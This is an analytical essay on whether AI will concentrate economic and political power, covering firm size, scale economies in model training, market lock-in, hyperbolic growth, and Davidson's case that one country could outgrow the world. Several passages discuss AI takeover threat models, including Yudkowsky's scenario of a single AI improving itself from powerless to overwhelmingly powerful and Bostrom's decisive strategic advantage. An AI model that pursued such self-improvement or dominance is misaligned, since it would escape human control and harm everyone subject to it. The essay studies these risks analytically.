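AI could also make markets cheaper to use. Software agents could search thousands of suppliers, compare their offers and draft contracts within seconds. Coase noted that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than it reduced the cost of organising work inside firms. In the earlier example, halving management costs let the firm grow from 100 tasks to 200. If AI also cut the cost of using the market from $1,000 to $100, the firm would shrink to 20 tasks.

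Hanson likewise thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman expected from shared values. A partial reply, based on Dai's argument, is that a seller's AI can't assume a buyer's AI is honest, while copies working for one owner can expect honest answers from each other. AI may therefore enlarge firms where mistrust is the main obstacle to dealing with outsiders, and shrink them where the main obstacle is search and paperwork.

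The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that there would be one general agent to copy. In *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he expects many specialised systems, each with a bounded task such as translation or chip design, which together could do everything a general agent could. Dai objects that these services would have agency problems with one another, so a single agent would improve faster. But a system that aims only to translate the text in front of it has little to gain from misleading a chip designer. Drexler was partly wrong, since the leading companies now sell general-purpose models. But many separate firms adapt those models to their own tasks, which looks more like a market in services than like one agent running everything.

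Even if enormous organisations prove more efficient, none of them has to dominate the rest. The person who wrote the profile on extreme power concentration for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours made this point in reply to Dai. If several countries have similarly capable AI, they can all discover that a single system runs an economy best, and none pulls ahead. On this view, scale leads to extreme concentration of power only when combined with a large gap in capability.

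This argument is convincing about the balance of power between countries, but it leaves out the balance within them. A government that ran its whole economy through copies of one AI would have enormous power over its citizens even if every rival government did the same. Shah expected existing institutions to stop private companies from becoming that powerful, and worried more about governments that their people could no longer control.

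### Train once, deploy many

AI developers already have large economies of scale, whatever happens to agency costs. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain that training a general model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use costs much less, and each further answer costs very little. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. One model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

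Spending on computing for the largest models had roughly tripled every year, and at that rate a market of fixed size can support fewer and fewer developers. But the market has also roughly tripled every year. Korinek and Vipra put it at $3 billion in 2023, and the writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Training costs may have grown more slowly than that trend, since Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high.

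The research group Epoch AI argues that there are increasing returns to computing power itself, because a developer can train a model once and then deploy any number of copies. Let T be the computing power that goes into training and I the computing power that goes into running copies. The argument makes two assumptions. Running twice as many copies produces twice as much output. And developers can trade one kind of computing for the other, for instance by training a model less and having it attempt each problem several times. With x times less training, they need x^c times more computing to run it. Reducing T to a single unit in this way means multiplying I by T^c, so output is proportional to

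I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A company with twice as many chips can double both T and I, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or 4 if c is 1. If c were only 0.2, output would still rise by a factor of 2.3.

These returns cannot increase forever, because the trade-off typically works over only a few factors of ten and every product takes a minimum amount of computing. The calculation also holds prices constant, but if a company produces four times as many answers and the price falls by three quarters, its revenue stays the same.

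Neural scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing power and data used to train it, describe diminishing returns to training alone, so they may seem to contradict a fourfold gain. If error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, doubling the computing power removes only 3.4 percent of the error, and halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. But returns to training and running together can still increase, because every copy benefits from better training. Even if doubling the training made each copy only 10 percent more productive, doubling both training and running would multiply output by 2.2.

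Small reductions in error can also be very valuable. A model that gets 2 percent of steps wrong completes a 100-step task without a mistake 13 percent of the time, while one that gets 1 percent wrong does so 37 percent of the time. For a similar reason, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, assume that raising both computing power and data by 1 percent yields 1.3 percent more economic value. They chose that number to illustrate how models gain new abilities as they cross thresholds, rather than estimating it from data.

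All of this favours large developers, but not necessarily large customers. A firm with three employees can rent the same model as a bank and pay only for what it uses.

### Whether users lock in the leader

The economist Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s that when a technology improves as more people adopt it, a small early lead can lock it in even if a rival would have been better. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have linked digital technology to superstar incomes, because the owner of a product that costs almost nothing to copy can serve an entire market.

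In AI, the usual candidate for lock-in is data from users. A better model attracts more users, and their conversations help to train the next version. Zhang and Zhang model when this loop would give one company the whole market. On their assumptions about demand, a company whose model is 10 percent more capable than those of three equal rivals would win about 30 percent of the market at the same price, instead of 25 percent. It then collects more data than each rival, but its older data lose value as users' questions change. The leader eventually takes the whole market if companies collect data fast enough relative to this decay, and otherwise its advantage fades. Zhang and Zhang assume in their baseline case that collection is too slow for the leader to take over, so their model does not show which outcome to expect in the real industry.

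Korinek and Vipra give reasons to think the loop is fairly weak. Unlike members of a social network, ChatGPT users gain little when other people join, and models don't improve mainly because of users' data. They also cite a result by Joshua Gans that learning from data can favour the companies that are behind, if the benefit of each additional batch of data shrinks fast enough. Habit may protect a leader better than data does, since it makes users much harder to win away.

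So far the market has not tipped towards a single company. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), yet the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's model first in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). Users' habits have not stopped other companies from growing either. PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) that the number of people using Google's app had grown by more than half in a year.

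Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading AI companies can charge. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American companies that have adopted such models, according to a congressional report described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026).

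Prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen sharply. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites a fall from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between 2021 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Falling prices are limited evidence of competition, because better chips and software would reduce a monopolist's costs too. But a monopolist would have kept more of the savings, and Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

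Korinek and Vipra describe another kind of increasing returns, which would not show up in prices or user numbers. If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the best internal model might pull further ahead with each new model. The leading companies now have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the gap between the companies could be wider than it appears in public rankings.

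## Whether a lead in AI would grow into dominance

How much a gap between companies or countries matters in the long run depends on the kind of growth that follows. Suppose that one economy is twice the size of another. If both grow by 2 percent a year, each is about 2.2 times as large after 40 years, and the first is still twice the size of the second. Exponential growth at equal rates preserves ratios. Hyperbolic growth widens them, because the larger economy grows faster. The simplest hyperbolic curve is

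Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the starting size and the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. With k = 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing by 2 percent per period and an economy of size 1 by 1 percent. After 40 periods the first has reached 2/0.2, which is 10, and the second 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A ratio of 2 has become a ratio of 6.

The smaller economy follows the same curve as the larger one with a constant delay of 50 periods, but the ratio of their sizes rises as growth speeds up. An economy that is one year behind is about 3 percent smaller if economies double every 25 years, and about 4,000 times smaller if they double every month.

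Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Under increasing returns to scale, a modest lead in AI could grow into such an advantage without any fighting. But this assumes that each economy grows only from its own output and ideas, and that nobody intervenes.

### Does self-improvement stay inside one project?

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a more extreme version of this idea in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful by improving itself. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent. Both thought machine intelligence could make the economy grow far faster, but they disagreed mainly about whether one project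 could keep the gains to itself.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses each of its tools to improve the others and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

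Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. If a tool makes one twentieth of a team's work 50 percent better, the team improves by only 2.5 percent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool does the same for half of the work, the team improves by 25 percent. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste text, but he could not improve his researchers' brains. An AI that did its own research could improve its own thinking, which is the most important part of the work.

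Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which sustains itself if each neutron leads on average to at least one more. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same average and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own software can benefit almost at once, but if it needs better chips, it has to wait for a factory to make them. A sudden local takeoff therefore depends on how far an AI can improve through software alone. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this feedback loop.

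Yudkowsky also asked why, if knowledge has increasing returns, the most advanced country does not already widen its lead over the rest. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did widen their lead over chimpanzees, because no human gene for a better brain ever reached the chimpanzee population.

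Yudkowsky expected AI projects to resemble separate species, because their designs would be too different for one system to use what another had learned. Hanson expected developers to converge on common standards and trade improvements, as most software companies do. Yudkowsky thought that very high returns would make the leader dominant whether or not projects shared improvements. If one discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to make the same discovery in that time.

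So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. OpenAI's early lead with GPT-4, for example, did not last. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later online discussion of whose predictions had held up better, one participant argues that Yudkowsky greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with the amount of resources. Yudkowsky also gets some credit in the discussion, because language models still have no good way to directly exchange what they have learned. But developers can train one model on another's answers, and they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

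That record comes mostly from years when AI did little of the research, so it does not test the case Yudkowsky had in mind. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson says that a local explosion would need a method of self-improvement that was far faster than any before it, worked on a wide range of tasks, and kept working over many orders of magnitude. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic falls far short of that, although the early stage of a compounding loop might look much the same.

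### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country is a more plausible candidate for dominance than a small project, because it starts with factories, power stations and a large workforce. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. Davidson argues that once AI can do all work, growth becomes hyperbolic, and the ratio of the largest economy's output to that of the others keeps growing. Davidson then tests the argument against four objections, and calls the conclusions tentative.

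The first is trade. If countries trade freely, the unit that grows is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give the United States about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Since a share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, the comparison works only with the ratio of American output to everyone else's. If that ratio rose eightfold, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is 73 percent of the total. The precedent is rather weak, because Britain started from a small share and never came close to half. A bloc has an easier task, since the United States and its allies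 already produce more than half of world output.

The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Without the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential machines for producing advanced chips, American chipmakers would have to rediscover much of its know-how. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere by two thirds. The leader would still have more than half of the world's output, and it would recover quickly. An economy that doubles every year would recover in 19 months, and one that doubles every week would recover in 11 days. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to obtain terms that preserve its lead.

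This reply holds only if everyone loses the same fraction of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of its output, while the others keep trading with one another and lose only one third of theirs. The leader's share falls to 43 percent, and the others now grow faster than it does.

### Diffusion

Davidson finds the objection from diffusion the most convincing. The leader has to discover new technology, which everyone else can then copy. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer.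 Rivals can also take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to help industry grow abroad. AI would give them abundant mental work to sell, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by showing German manufacturers how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales, making the country poorer in the short run for the sake of a larger share of the world economy later.

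Diffusion also has to be fast enough to keep rivals close to the leader. If rivals take six months to copy each advance and the leading economy doubles every year, they will be about 30 percent smaller than the leader. If it doubles every month, they will be 1/64 its size. Copying might speed up too, because rivals would have AI engineers. But a country that had much weaker AI, or relied on the leader for access, might still copy at roughly human speed. Whether copying would keep pace with growth seems to be the most important uncertainty in the argument, and current experience provides little evidence about it because no economy has ever doubled in a month.

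The last objection is that the leading group would set a precedent for its own division. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer not to start. Davidson doubts that this would stop a single country, whose government could prevent a faction from breaking away, or a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy. The objection applies more strongly to an alliance of convenience, which would have neither a common government nor a shared ideology to hold it together.

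Davidson concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The leader could then make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

A single company would be better than a country at coordinating such an effort, but it would need far more physical capital than any company has. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion. To overtake the rest within nine months, before rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI arrived. At that pace the company would need almost nine years, even if everyone else's capital did not grow. Davidson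 later added that a software intelligence explosion beforehand would make faster doubling more plausible.

### Coups and export controls

Davidson sees two ways a country might come to make the effort. The United States and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips until authoritarian countries have no access to advanced AI, or there could be a coup. In a democracy, exporters would lobby against a ban on their best sales, and many voters would object to impoverishing friendly countries. After a coup, a small group that ran the government and the economy with obedient AI could ignore both.

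This widens the argument about AI-enabled coups. The usual worry is that a ruler with AI soldiers and officials would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse an order. Such a ruler would still face foreign powers with larger economies, but if the ruler's country could outgrow them, a coup there could lead to control of the whole world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies and races for resources in space among the challenges of very fast progress, and on Davidson's argument, the rise of such an autocracy could decide who wins those races. The argument also complicates the case for export controls, because the controls that keep advanced AI away from authoritarian rivals would be very useful to a group that later seized power at home.

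### Whether attack or defence gains from scale

Davidson deliberately leaves out war. Countries that expected to become irrelevant might attack while they still could, and the leader might not want to wait for growth to make it dominant. In simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*) find that when attacker and defender both invest more, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

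In one model of an invasion, the defender has to spread its army along a border while the attacker chooses where to strike. Suppose the border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division per side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. If both sides have two divisions, the defender can put only a fifth of a division at each point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses two fifths of each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. If both sides have five divisions, each attacking division meets half a division and none gets through. Increasing the size of both armies therefore helps the attacker only while the border still has gaps.

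Software flaws work similarly. Suppose that an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability p, and that the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it and the defender does not, so the share of flaws open to attack is

p × (1 − p)

With 1,000 flaws, 90 are open when p is 0.1. The number peaks at 250 when p is 0.5, then falls to 90 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.99. Better tools for finding flaws therefore make software less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

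The formula assumes that the two sides search equally well and independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that repairs are complete and immediate. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Slow repairs would favour the attacker. If defenders repaired only half the flaws they found, the open share would be p × (1 − p/2), which keeps rising as p grows, up to 50 percent.

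By 2026, AI was good enough at this work to make the question practical. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model because of its hacking ability, but let selected organisations use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. On the defenders' side, Anthropic reported in October, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, which is as good as finding every flaw in that class. But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software, and none of this evidence shows which side of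 the peak most software is on.

It is also wrong to assume equal skill when one side has a clear lead. If the attacker finds 90 percent of flaws and the defender independently finds and repairs 10 percent, the attacker can exploit 81 percent. But if the defender found and repaired 99 percent, the attacker could exploit at most 1 percent, however skilled it became. That could still be too many if a single flaw gives access to something vital, but a weaker country could protect much of its software without catching up.

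Missile defence would not protect a country's rivals if it outgrew the rest of the world, because it could build more missiles than they could stop. If each missile meets one interceptor that works 80 percent of the time, on average two missiles out of ten get through, and 200 out of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could launch enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.
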